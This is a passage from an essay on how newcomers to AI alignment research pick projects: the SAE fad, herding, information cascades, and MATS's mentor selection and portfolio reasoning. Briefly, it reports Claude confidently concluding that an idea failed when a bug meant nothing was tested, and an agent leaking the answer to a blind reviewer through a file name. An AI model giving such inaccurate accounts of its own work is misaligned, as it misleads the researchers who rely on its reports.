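One reason may be that practice projects often have a use beyond practice. Applicants to Nanda's own stream spend 12 to 20 hours on a small research project and submit a write-up. MATS also encourages applicants to do self-directed projects and publish what they find. Someone who gets into a fellowship with an SAE project already has the code, some knowledge of the literature, and perhaps a few readers. If they switch methods, they lose part of that advantage just when they need to produce a paper.

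The plan can also take a long time. At 10 hours a week, Nanda's 200 hours of basics take 20 weeks, and the throwaway projects take another 8 to 16. A part-time newcomer would therefore start their first full project after about seven or eight months, by which time a year-long fad might be mostly over.

People who stay with a method may know that it has gone out of fashion. Chanin, the fellow behind most of the SAE papers from winter 2024-25, had specialised in SAEs and was still studying them in 2026. By then he was the active developer of SAELens, according to Neuronpedia. His new benchmark was designed to help explain why SAEs perform poorly. Some newcomers also look for the current frontier before they commit to anything. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer's notes on mechanistic interpretability, attempts this and warns of "traps that can waste hundreds of hours".

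### What coding agents can now do

The training argument holds only if the newcomer does the work. But the qualities that make a project good for a beginner, such as quick experiments and a clear score, also make it easy to hand to an AI agent.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes having Claude try to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. The benchmark uses artificial activations made by mixing about 16,000 known features, so researchers can check which ones an SAE has found. The best existing SAE had an F1 of 0.88, and a probe trained with the correct answers reached 0.97. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

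Chanin gave Claude Opus 4.6 a file of instructions and ran it in a loop. In each round it proposed an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. F1 rose to 0.95 overnight and matched the probe's 0.97 within another day, with occasional input from him.

Five changes produced the improvement. Two were already options in Chanin's code, one was his own idea, and Claude came up with the other two after reading papers online. The more important of Claude's two adapts a 2010 algorithm that Chanin, an SAE specialist, had never heard of. A normal SAE calculates the strengths *h* once. Claude's version then calculates what the copy ẑ missed, passes that error back through the encoder, adds 0.3 times the result to the first estimate, and keeps only the strongest items.

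Some of the gain may be due to luck, because an agent that tries many ideas on one benchmark will keep some that scored well by chance. If 40 useless changes each move the score randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best will look like an improvement of about 0.02. Chanin agrees that some of this probably happened. On SAEs for real language models, the new encoder seemed to fail at the original setting, and weaker settings gave no clear result. Two weeks earlier, another researcher had set several Claude agents on the same benchmark and reached 0.989 with a different method, but had not tested it on a real model.

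Agents have done well on other alignment problems with a clear score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine Claude agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding, but it gave no statistically significant improvement on one of Anthropic's production models. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

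Agents also converge on the same ideas. When Anthropic did not give each agent a different starting point, the agents quickly settled on similar approaches and made much less progress. In a follow-up from August 2026, Anthropic had Claude work on ten alignment failures, and 98% of its proposals for reducing flattery used one published technique. A newcomer who applies a familiar method to a standard benchmark is therefore competing with agents at work they already do cheaply and in large quantities.

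### What an easy project still teaches

BlueDot, which provides introductory courses, has changed its advice to fit these tools. *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises newcomers with 30 hours for a first project to let an agent write all the code, so that they can spend their time on research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. If an experiment takes minutes to set up instead of a day, they can run more experiments and get more practice at choosing them. Agents may speed up feedback on the slower skills in Nanda's table.

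Newcomers who have AI write their code may not learn to recognise a broken experiment. BlueDot suggests asking the model that wrote the code to explain it until the newcomer is confident that the code is right. But in one of Chanin's rounds, a bug meant that the experiment tested nothing, and Claude confidently concluded that the idea did not work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. A MATS fellow from early 2026 had similar trouble with blind reviews. Claude would ask a second agent to guess which behaviour a dataset showed, but give it a file whose name included the behaviour. Beginners need some experience of their own to catch such errors. Nanda recommends that people use AI heavily for research code, but write their own code first when learning a new library and redo key experiments by hand if an agent wrote most of the original.

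Mentors may also have less use for simple projects. Willison (2026) quotes the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to ask a student to run a short test of whether an idea was promising, and can now do this himself with Claude Code and a few days of computing. If other mentors do the same, newcomers will lose some of the small tasks that used to lead to larger ones.

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They still wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, but organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Interviewees also thought experienced engineers got more out of AI tools, because junior engineers often accept poorly designed code. These are impressions from interviews, and the forecasts could be wrong, but the findings suggest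 that a working experiment will count for less on a CV.

Programmes still test technical skill. MATS asks applicants for empirical work to be strong in Python "with and without AI coding tools", and for winter 2027 it used standard assessments of both research taste and technical implementation. It is unclear how useful a coding test is to mentors. In the unsigned analysis of MATS selection data, scores on an earlier coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Most people with low scores never became fellows and therefore had no ratings, so coding ability may still matter. The most consistent predictor of good ratings was an applicant's publication record.

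An agent could now write nearly all the code for the medical-advice project, so a mentor reading the write-up would learn more from the newcomer's choices than from the code. Those choices include whether to put the novelist's surgeon in the test messages, whether to try a random direction, and whether to change the item's label after reading the 20 requests the item missed.

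## The view that newcomers crowd into what is easy and admired

Advice that suits one beginner can be bad for a field if hundreds follow it. Critics think something like this has happened in alignment research, and they offer three kinds of explanation. The first is selection, in which people who take on tractable problems are more likely to stay in the field. The second is copying, in which newcomers treat other people's choices as evidence of what is worth doing. The third is reputation, in which newcomers choose work that reviewers and employers will recognise, even if they privately think other work is better. Copying and reputation are both forms of herding, in which people choose a method because others chose it and give their own judgement less weight. Selection can fill a field with similar work without herding.

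### Selection: who stays in the field

The best-known version of the selection argument comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares the field to the drunk in an old joke, who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see. The argument follows two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have similar backgrounds and both join a programme like MATS or get a short grant:

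1. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.
2. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard and realises that she is getting nowhere. She moves to technical governance. She might also burn out, or lose her funding because she has nothing to show.
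3. Bob has some small but tangible results. He feels that he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him.
4. The funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something. They can't easily measure whether it makes AI any safer, so they reward what they can see.
5. The same thing happens to many other newcomers, until most people in the field work on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter.

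The effect can be large even if everyone chooses sensibly. Alice is right to stop, and the funders respond to the information they have. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and a tractable one, and each year 80% of the people on the tractable problem continue but only 40% of those on the hard one do. After three years, about 26 people remain on the tractable problem and 3 on the hard one. Nearly 90% of the remaining researchers then work on the tractable problem, although only half of the newcomers chose it.

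Wentworth concedes that the easy problems may be the right ones to work on. Selection would fill the field with tractable work whether or not they are, so the amount of such work is no evidence that researchers are making a mistake. A critic would have to show that these are the wrong problems, and Wentworth mostly leaves that argument to other posts.

The model also doesn't fully explain first projects. Newcomers choose these before any of them has had time to drop out, so selection can only affect the choice through people who stayed in earlier years and now mentor, write tutorials or review applications. Three of Nanda's 2023 MATS fellows wrote a paper together about one component of GPT-2, and two of them show how this might work. Arthur Conmy was a MATS mentor by summer 2024, and Callum McDougall wrote the ARENA tutorials that Nanda recommends to beginners. The third, Cody Rushing, left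 interpretability despite having a good result in it. Nanda mentioned in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Rushing now works on AI control at the research organisation Redwood Research.

#### The "flinching away" model

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because individual newcomers also seem to drift towards easier problems. In his example, Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that if an AI system tampers with its sensors, some failures become impossible to detect and trial and error no longer works. She wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier.

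According to Wentworth, the justification comes afterwards. Carol might say that a simpler version of the problem is a useful step, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. As evidence, Wentworth mentions a workshop on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where participants apparently kept adding a simplifying assumption and then insisting the puzzle was impossible without it.

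This claim is difficult to test because any reason Carol gives for her choice could count as a rationalisation. When a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* asked whether people really do this, another replied that five years earlier people had said openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else. Those people had considered how working on the hard problem would affect their income and friendships, which is closer to the reputation explanation than to flinching without noticing.

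#### Replies to Wentworth

Several commenters defended the choice of tractable problems. One pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are hard and important, so most of them must be wrong, and someone who refuses to give up on a "core" problem may spend years on an irrelevant one. This commenter guessed that such persistence had historically harmed the field about as much as streetlighting. Another thought Alice and Bob's story ended well, with one more person in technical governance and some incremental progress on debate. A third sympathised with the drunk, who might at least find his keys if they happen to be under the light.

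This is a good defence of the first few people under the streetlight, but a weaker one of a crowd. Suppose the keys have a 10% chance of being under the light and a 90% chance of being in the dark park. Each person who searches the right place has a 30% chance of finding them under the light, but only a 1% chance in the park. The first searcher therefore has a 3% chance of success under the light and a 0.9% chance in the park, so the light is the better place to start. But a fifth person under the light would add only 0.7 percentage points to the chance of finding the keys, because the first four would probably have found them if they were there, so that person would do better to search the park.

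Wentworth blames university effective altruism clubs, which he thinks bring in ordinary science and engineering students who lack the technical background to make progress on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc and have them form a mostly separate community. A commenter who knew MATS's figures replied that only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. In the most recent round, student groups were only the sixth most common source of applicants. These figures undermine Wentworth's account of recruitment, but not the selection model, which would apply to anyone whose funders reward visible progress.

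About a year later, reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* were still divided. One thought 80% of the post amounted to a complaint that the average alignment researcher has different taste from Wentworth. The same reviewer repeated a point from the original discussion, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Another found the descriptions of streetlighting and flinching insightful, but thought people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the main problem.

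### Copying: other people's choices as evidence

Selection takes years, but copying can begin with the third person to choose, as the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people who reason correctly can all make the same wrong choice.

Suppose one of two methods is better, and newcomers choose between them one at a time. Each newcomer has a private judgement that is right 60% of the time. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

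- The first newcomer has nothing else to go on and follows their own judgement.
- The second newcomer does the same if their judgement agrees with the first choice. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin.
- If the first two chose the same method, the third newcomer should choose it too. Even if their own judgement favours the other method, the two earlier choices slightly outweigh it, and the popular method still has a 53% chance of being the better one.
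- The fourth newcomer learns nothing from the third choice, since the third newcomer would have made it regardless. They are in the same position and also copy, as does everyone after them.

This is an information cascade. The probabilities for the first two newcomers are:

Both choose the better method: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48

Both choose the worse method: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.28

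They choose differently: 1 − 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.24

If they choose differently, their choices cancel out and the next two newcomers start afresh. The probability that the group eventually settles on the better method is therefore:

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28) ≈ 0.63

A group of any size is therefore barely more likely than one person to choose the better method. If 101 newcomers instead wrote down their own judgements before seeing anyone else's, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The cascade loses nearly all of this information because only the first few choices reveal what anybody thinks. In 94% of cases, it starts within the first four newcomers. Better judgement helps, but copying still adds little. If each newcomer is right 80% of the time, the group settles on the better method 86% of the time.

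#### How well the model fits alignment research

The most important difference is that newcomers in alignment research can see results as well as choices. A cascade rests on very little evidence, so it is easy to break. In the example, a single public test that is right only 60% of the time and favours the other method is enough to make the next newcomer follow their own judgement again. Papers reporting that a popular method has failed should therefore end a mistaken cascade fairly soon.

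Newcomers mostly see successes. Several commenters on Wentworth's post worried that alignment researchers rarely write up failed projects. Suppose a popular method works in 10% of 50 projects and an unpopular one works in 20% of 10 projects. If researchers publish only what works, a newcomer will find five papers on the popular method and two on the other, and may conclude that the popular method is better.

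Even careful papers can have this effect. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people outside a field hear about its exciting examples but not the caveats, and that by his own rule of thumb 95% of readers on Twitter never get past the first post of a thread. He mentioned Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic altered by strengthening an SAE item for the Golden Gate Bridge, so that it kept bringing up the bridge. Many people were excited about it, but very few asked him whether written instructions to the model could have done the same. (He thinks they probably couldn't quite.)

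The comparison with 101 independent judgements also overstates how reliable the majority is, because newcomers learn from the same tutorials and often hear from the same people. According to the commenter with the MATS figures, the two most common sources of applicants were personal recommendations and posts on X. If all 101 newcomers take their opinion from the same post, the majority opinion is no more reliable than that post.

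Fellowships also differ in timing, because they admit people in batches. If 61 fellows chose independently and at the same time, the majority would be right about 94% of the time, and the next cohort could copy that majority with some confidence. A mistaken cascade is more likely when the first batch already looks to the same few people for guidance.

Finally, in the model, a method's value does not depend on how many people use it. In research, additional users can improve the tools and tutorials, which is part of the training argument, but they can also use up the easy discoveries. A newcomer who copies others to get better tools may be choosing well even if the earlier users knew nothing about the method's merits.

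### Reputation: what reviewers and employers recognise

At the end of the winter 2023-24 programme, MATS asked its fellows about the obstacles to a successful career in AI safety. Over 60% named their publication record, making it the most common obstacle, ahead of funding. The number who named it had fallen since the start of the programme, whereas it had risen during the previous summer's programme. MATS thought the winter fellows had focused more deliberately on a publishable project, instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they could not publish.

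Fellows also had to impress funders quickly. During the ten-week programme they wrote a research plan, which MATS had designed around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. Of the 42 fellows who then applied to the fund to continue their research, 30 received grants.

One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that incentives keep almost all junior researchers in a "paper grind" for too long. The commenter considered one good paper very valuable, because it proves that someone can do the work, but had since left the grind and was much happier. They would have left sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress. They advised people with stable funding to spend more time learning first, since hard problems require deeper understanding than a newcomer can gain during a project at MATS.

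The need for a paper favours popular methods only if they make papers easier to produce. This may have been true of mechanistic interpretability, since it made up a larger share of MATS's listed papers than of its projects in summer 2023. The survey had no question about why fellows chose their method.

#### Failing with the crowd and failing alone

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described another reason to follow the crowd in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). They modelled managers who choose investments and want future employers to think well of them. Managers with good judgement tend to notice the same signs and therefore agree with each other. If several managers fail together, an employer may assume that the signs were misleading even to the good ones, but a manager who fails alone does not have this excuse.

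A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of all newcomers have good judgement. These people all reach the same conclusion about which of two methods is better, and they are right 80% of the time. Everyone else guesses. An employer is considering two newcomers, Dana and Eli, and assumes that both followed their own judgement. The employer starts with a 50% estimate that Dana has good judgement and changes it after learning which method was better:

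| | Eli chose the same method | Eli chose the other method |
|---|---|---|
| Dana chose the better method | 65% | 53% |
| Dana chose the worse method | 46% | 13% |

Dana loses much more by failing alone than by failing together with Eli. If Dana sees Eli's choice first and cares only about the employer's opinion, copying him is safer as long as his method has more than about a 12% chance of being the better one, so Dana might copy Eli despite being fairly sure that he is wrong.

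The example depends on the employer not realising that Dana copied, because an employer who knew this would learn little about Dana from the agreement. Alignment employers can also read a newcomer's paper and see whether the experiments were careful and the conclusions honest, while the employers in Scharfstein and Stein's model see only what a manager chose and how it turned out. Researchers can also gain a good reputation by being different. In the discussion of the flinching model, the commenter who doubted that people avoid hard problems also argued that other researchers reward someone who points out an important new difficulty.

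Reputation seems most likely to affect newcomers when reviewers have little time and rely on quick signals, such as a familiar topic or a conference's name. A mentor who has worked with someone for ten weeks has much better evidence of that person's judgement than their choice of method.

### Insiders who partly agree

Before Wentworth's post, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) had already argued, in one section, that too many junior researchers do interpretability instead of other technical work. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Segerie wrote that the post described the same failure and that the problem affected the whole field to some degree. He was highly sceptical that recruiting physicists would help.

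Nanda discussed similar criticisms in late 2023, around the time of the MATS cohort that did the most interpretability. In a written dialogue called *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, he agreed that the field was not yet practically useful outside interpretability itself, but hesitated to say it was very far from being useful. His critics wanted him and his fellows to try to do something immediately useful, or to test whether the field's most ambitious hopes were realistic. They saw less value in projects that extended mediocre results to bigger models. Nanda asked for concrete suggestions to pass on to his "new army of MATS scholars".

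They differed more on how much justification a project needs at the start. Nanda wondered whether it might be enough for a direction to look promising and get some feedback from reality. One critic wanted either a measurable task that the method could get better at over time or a clear argument that the research would eventually be useful. But the same critic considered mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some of the field's resources, so their objection was mainly to the kind and quantity of the work.

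By July 2025, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda expected mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other areas of AI safety. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised this as the field being "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". Nanda gave several reasons:

- Many people find the subject fascinating. He called it "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that technically minded people can't resist, and included himself among those it had attracted.
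- Beginners can get started easily, as his guide also points out, and newer areas such as AI control and model organisms have less developed teaching materials.
- Several researchers in the field are good at presenting their work in an exciting way, whereas he thinks most AI safety researchers are bad at marketing.

Most of these reasons concern the field's appeal to each newcomer. People who find the same puzzle fascinating may all choose it without copying each other or thinking about their careers. But Nanda also said that researchers in a young field systematically favour projects where they think they can make progress, because they expect most things to fail and any success is exciting. This is close to Wentworth's view, though Nanda runs an interpretability team and would normally have an interest in attracting people to the subject.

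Nanda also said that "the current fraction is too high", but he meant only the share of researchers trying to reverse-engineer models completely. He had become more optimistic about less ambitious uses of interpretability and did not want the field to shrink. He thought AI safety as a whole had far too few people, so every area, including interpretability, needed more good researchers.

He also thinks people exaggerate how easily a researcher can switch areas. He believes he would be much less effective in another field, partly because short feedback loops motivate him. The best newcomers may owe their success to a similarly close match with their subject. Some people who came because the work fascinated them would not otherwise be working on safety, so moving them to a neglected area may not be realistic.

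However, he recommends a more neglected area to newcomers who have no preference. He advises newcomers to try several subjects and apply widely, because they can easily learn only about interpretability, like it and never look at anything else.

### Telling the explanations apart

Selection, copying and reputation can all fill a field with similar projects. So can a shared reason, such as a good new tool that many newcomers independently decide to use. Different evidence would support each of them:

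| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Selection | First projects vary, but people who start on hard problems leave more often |
| Copying | Newcomers choose differently if they have to decide before seeing what others chose |
| Reputation | Newcomers privately prefer another method, and those with secure funding are more likely to use it |
| A shared reason | Newcomers still choose the same method when they can't see each other's choices and don't need a paper |

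A fellowship could collect much of this evidence with fairly little effort. It could ask applicants to rank several methods by importance, then show a random half of them what the previous cohort had worked on and ask everyone to choose a project. If the applicants who saw this chose the popular methods more often than the others did, they were probably copying. If many applicants in both groups chose a method they had ranked low, the fellowship could ask whether they expected it to lead to a paper or a job. Following the same people for two or three years would show who dropped out.

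During the SAE wave, the share of MATS's interpretability papers that involved SAEs roughly doubled within half a year. That is too fast for selection, the gradual departure of people working on harder problems, to be the main cause, and most of the authors had only just started their fellowships. Copying, reputation and a shared reason for choosing SAEs could each have caused such a fast increase. But a few mentors co-wrote most of the SAE papers from summer 2024, so the increase may have depended more on them than on newcomers following each other.

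## The view that programmes should hold a varied portfolio

If a few mentors can change what a whole cohort works on, so can whoever chooses the mentors. People who favour a varied portfolio of research directions within a programme want programmes to use this influence deliberately. Their argument can hold even if every newcomer picked the method with the best chance of success. The field may still end up with too many people on that method, because each newcomer considers only their own project and nobody considers how many people are working on the method in total.

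### MATS's reasons for rebalancing

After its winter 2023-24 cohort, in which interpretability featured in half of the final talks, MATS said that a mentor's value depends on which other mentors the programme has already chosen. A mentor whose work complements the others' may add much more than another mentor on a well-covered agenda. MATS therefore wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that could still help if some of the agendas failed.

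MATS also considered what would happen without its support, since a mentor who can already recruit students through a university gains less from the programme. It used similar reasoning to decide how many fellows each mentor should have, because giving a new mentor one fellow could be worth more than giving an experienced mentor an eighth fellow.

MATS also worried that it might steer the field without intending to, because its cohorts had about 60 fellows and it estimated that the whole field had only about 500 technical researchers. One unbalanced cohort makes little difference, but several in a row start to matter. If 100 of those 500 researchers did interpretability, their share would be 20%. Adding 60 fellows, 44% of whom did interpretability, would raise it to 23% if everyone stayed, and three such cohorts would raise it to 26%.

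MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been "relatively over-represented", although would-be fellows and mentors were still very interested in it. It therefore planned to shift places from interpretability to oversight and control in summer 2024. It also wanted more governance mentors and an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose all the mentors. MATS reported that the summer 2024 cohort had at least four governance mentors.

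This reasoning supports variety but does not show how much is enough. The right amount depends on how likely each method is to work and how quickly the value of extra projects on the same method declines.

### A worked example

Suppose method A has a 30% chance of being workable and method B has a 20% chance, independently of each other. On a workable method, each project has a 10% chance of success. On an unworkable one, every project fails. If a programme puts all *n* of its projects on A, the chance of at least one success is:

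0.3 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

If it puts half of them on each method, the chance is:

1 − (1 − 0.3s) × (1 − 0.2s), where s = 1 − 0.9^(n/2)

Here *s* is the chance that at least one of *n*/2 projects succeeds if their method is workable. The results for three sizes of programme are:

| Projects | All on A | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 22.1% |
| 20 | 26% | 30% |

A programme with four projects should put them all on the better method, A, but a programme with 20 should spread them across methods. If A is workable, ten projects have a 65% chance of at least one success, and another ten raise this only to 88%. If A is not workable, all 20 projects fail, so adding projects on A can never raise the overall chance of a success above 30%.

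The best division of 20 projects is uneven, however, with 13 on A and 7 on B, which gives 30.5%. If the programme adds projects one at a time, wherever each helps most, the first six go to A and the seventh goes to B. Spreading projects across methods helps once one method is crowded, but the more promising method should still get most of them.

The newcomers would not arrive at this division by themselves. Each has a 3% chance of success on A and a 2% chance on B, however many others work on either, so all 20 have a reason to choose A. The programme would have to persuade seven of them to accept worse odds, or find seven people who prefer B anyway.

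The answer also depends on what the programme values. Putting everything on A produces an average of 0.6 successes, and the even split produces 0.5, so spreading makes sense only if the first success is worth much more than later ones. This is plausible when the aim is to find any method that works, because other researchers can then take it up, but less plausible when each project makes a small improvement and the improvements add up.

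#### When concentration does better

The calculation so far assumes that each project's chance of success does not depend on how many others use the same method. If 12 projects on A share code and advice, each might have a 12% chance instead of 10%. Putting all 12 on A would then give 23.5%, compared with 22.1% for an even split.

With 20 projects, better tools for A could not reverse the result in this way, because A has only a 30% chance of being workable and the even split already gives a 30% chance of success. But each project might be less likely to succeed in a group of ten than in a group of 20. If dividing the projects lowered each one's chance from 10% to 5%, the even split would give only a 19% chance of success. Concentration is better whenever dividing the projects lowers each one's chance below about 8%. If nobody could succeed on a method until 15 projects had built the necessary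 tools, the even split would produce nothing.

In early 2025, the leader of Dovetail, a small group that does mathematical research on the nature of agents, let its four fellows work on whatever interested them most, and they ended up with four separate projects. Dovetail later reported that the fellows collaborated less as a result, and that the leader found it harder to follow the projects and help with them. Some of the fellows would probably have been just as happy with a shared project.

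Spreading projects across methods also does little good if the methods are likely to fail together. Suppose B is a variant of A that can work only if A does. The even split of 20 projects then gives 24%, which is worse than putting them all on A. A programme that moved half of its SAE projects to transcoders would probably get little protection, because both methods rely on a sparse dictionary usefully describing what a model computes.

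### How MATS chose its mentors for winter 2024-25

MATS had plenty of choice when it put its plan into practice. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while the programme expected to have 80 places. MATS calls its procedure a "chain of trust": advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their projects. The selection of mentors had four steps:

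1. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 of them and got the 12 who were available. Six worked on control or on attacking models to find weaknesses, and six on some kind of interpretability. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents. Most of the advisers worked in several fields.
2. The advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in areas they knew well. They could also recommend a number of fellows for each mentor, and they had to declare conflicts of interest. The median applicant received four ratings.
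3. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more. It also chose some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to correct for biases that its advisers might share. In neglected areas, it gave special attention to the ratings of specialists.
4. MATS then decided how many fellows each mentor could have. When some mentors took fewer than it had offered, it gave the places to others and added mentors from a waiting list, again considering both ratings and variety. It ended up with 77 fellows.

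The third step is important because averages favour work that most reviewers already like. Suppose a specialist gives an agent foundations researcher a 9, and two advisers from other fields give a 6 and a 5. The average is 6.7, so this applicant ranks below someone who got three 7s. There was only one agent foundations adviser, and nearly every applicant got at least three ratings, so most of the ratings in that field must have come from advisers from other fields. The 5-to-7 band allowed MATS to accept an applicant like the one in this example despite the lower average.

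MATS accepted 29% of interpretability applicants, the lowest rate of any track, and 61% of oversight and control applicants, the highest. It keeps individual ratings confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it accepted a smaller share of interpretability applicants because they scored lower or because it wanted more variety.

In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS with Christian Smith, compared the programme to an index fund because it backs many theories of how to reduce the risk from AI, including "a few moonshots". The comparison is slightly misleading, because an index fund usually holds companies in proportion to their size. If MATS worked this way, it would have given interpretability about 28% of its mentor places, to match the field's share of applicants. It gave interpretability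 18%, which is closer to how an active fund manager chooses how much of each company to hold.

Kidd also gave a reason to keep some research that would normally take decades. AI systems might eventually do much of this work in a short time, and people can make it easier to hand over by developing the ideas now. This would justify including long-term theory even in a programme that expects very capable AI soon, provided AI systems can do that kind of research.

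### Objections to the procedure

#### Nobody outside can check the advisers

MATS at first published only the number of advisers in each field. One reader objected that these totals were not enough for anyone to audit the chain of trust, and asked for names. MATS replied that anonymity helps advisers give honest ratings, as in scientific peer review, and that the system depends on the integrity of MATS and its main funders, who run it. The reader answered that peer review was mostly not anonymous until recently, and suggested letting each adviser choose whether to be named.

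MATS later named ten of the 12 panel members, with their agreement, including Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey. All ten also advised on the summer 2025 cohort, along with five new people. Readers can now judge whether the panel is knowledgeable and whether it leaves out a school of thought. They still can't check any particular decision, such as the late acceptance of an applicant whom MATS describes only as very prominent in the field. MATS could make the process easier to check without revealing anyone's ratings by publishing how many mentors it accepted from the 5-to-7 rating band and in which tracks.

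#### The advisers may share the fashion

Senior researchers can follow fashions too, and Nanda and Sharkey had both helped to popularise SAEs. But half of the advisers worked on interpretability, yet its applicants had the lowest acceptance rate, so if the panel favoured its own fields, this did not help interpretability much. Half of the panel also worked on control, whose track had the highest acceptance rate. The panel may have replaced one fashion with a newer one, or the control applicants may have been better.

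A further worry is that the same people influence both MATS and its main funder. Jacob Haimes raised this in an interview with Kidd in February 2026, after Kidd said that MATS had built its selection committee from the experts whom Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) consulted on its own grants. Haimes thought it could be a warning sign if a programme's choice of mentors followed its funding. Kidd disagreed. He said that for at least two and a half years Coefficient Giving had trusted MATS's process and that MATS had not consulted it about which mentors to choose. Some other funders had been more selective, partly because they look for gaps Coefficient Giving has left.

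Kidd's answer deals with interference by the funder but not with shared mistakes. Suppose *n* reviewers are equally reliable and any two have errors with a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers, four are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and 12 to only 1.8. Enlarging the panel therefore helps very little unless the new reviewers think differently from the old ones. Kidd said that many worthwhile projects go unfunded, partly because it can be hard to reach the network of advisers funders listen to.

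#### Variety may mean weaker mentors

If a programme accepts a mentor who scored 5.5 over one who scored 6.8 for the sake of variety, its fellows may get worse supervision. If weaker mentors halve the success rate on method B to 5% in the worked example, the even split of 20 projects gives 26%, no better than putting everything on A. The best split, 15 projects on A and 5 on B, gives 27.3%. The programme should therefore still support a little work on B, but most of the benefit of variety is gone.

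Experienced mentors may be scarce in neglected fields. Dovetail's leader reported having produced no result in three years of research and being unable to keep up with the technical side of four people's projects. In the interview with Haimes, Kidd said that funders find it very hard to identify anything worth supporting that Coefficient Giving has not already funded, and he called this a strong claim.

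However, MATS's rule limits how much quality it can lose by choosing for variety. MATS did not normally reject anyone rated 7 or higher for the sake of variety, and it did not usually accept anyone rated below 5, so the possible loss was about two points on a ten-point scale. The ratings may not be precise enough for a difference of one point to mean much. MATS also had more people to choose from the following summer, when 115 applied to be mentors, and a larger pool makes it easier to find someone who is both good and different.

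### Programmes for less popular directions

Variety across the whole field matters more than variety within any one programme. Even the summer 2026 MATS cohort, with 120 fellows, was only about 5% or 6% of the people expected to finish an AI safety fellowship that year. A narrow programme can therefore still add variety to the field if it works on something that others neglect. It can also bring together enough people on the same topic to share tools and read each other's work, which is hard for one or two theorists in a large programme.

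#### PIBBSS

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence or PrincInt, brings in researchers who study intelligent behaviour in fields such as biology and the social sciences. Its *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship lists a wider portfolio of AI safety bets as one of the fellowship's benefits. The 2024 fellowship had 12 fellows, most of them with a PhD or working towards one. One studied how cooperation evolves among language models, another looked for ways to test models for consciousness, and a third worked on the mathematics of cause and effect at different levels of detail.

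Even a programme that exists to provide variety, such as PIBBSS, can drift towards popular methods. One of its 12 fellows studied SAEs, a share not far below that at MATS that summer. That fellow, a biomedical researcher, found that SAE features often become active together rather than independently, which matters to anyone who interprets them one at a time. According to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on that year, the projects also dealt more with current AI systems than in 2023, and the organisers wanted a better balance between technical and theoretical work in future.

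Six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome 7 out of 10 or higher, and one fellow was offered a postdoctoral position. These results are encouraging, but the mentors were rating work they had supervised themselves. The organisers also thought the fellows needed to be a more cohesive group, which may be harder when they have little research in common.

#### Dovetail and Iliad

Dovetail produced less in its first three months, in early 2025. Its four fellows wrote no papers and eight forum posts, of which four explained existing research, two contained small original results and two gave opinions. The leader had found in an earlier project, too, that newcomers need about three months just to learn the background. In an experimental field, someone can train a small model, run a test and write a paper in that time, even if the result is not what they expected. The leader attributed the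 lack of results partly to this difference and partly to their own level of skill, and extended the fellowship by four months.

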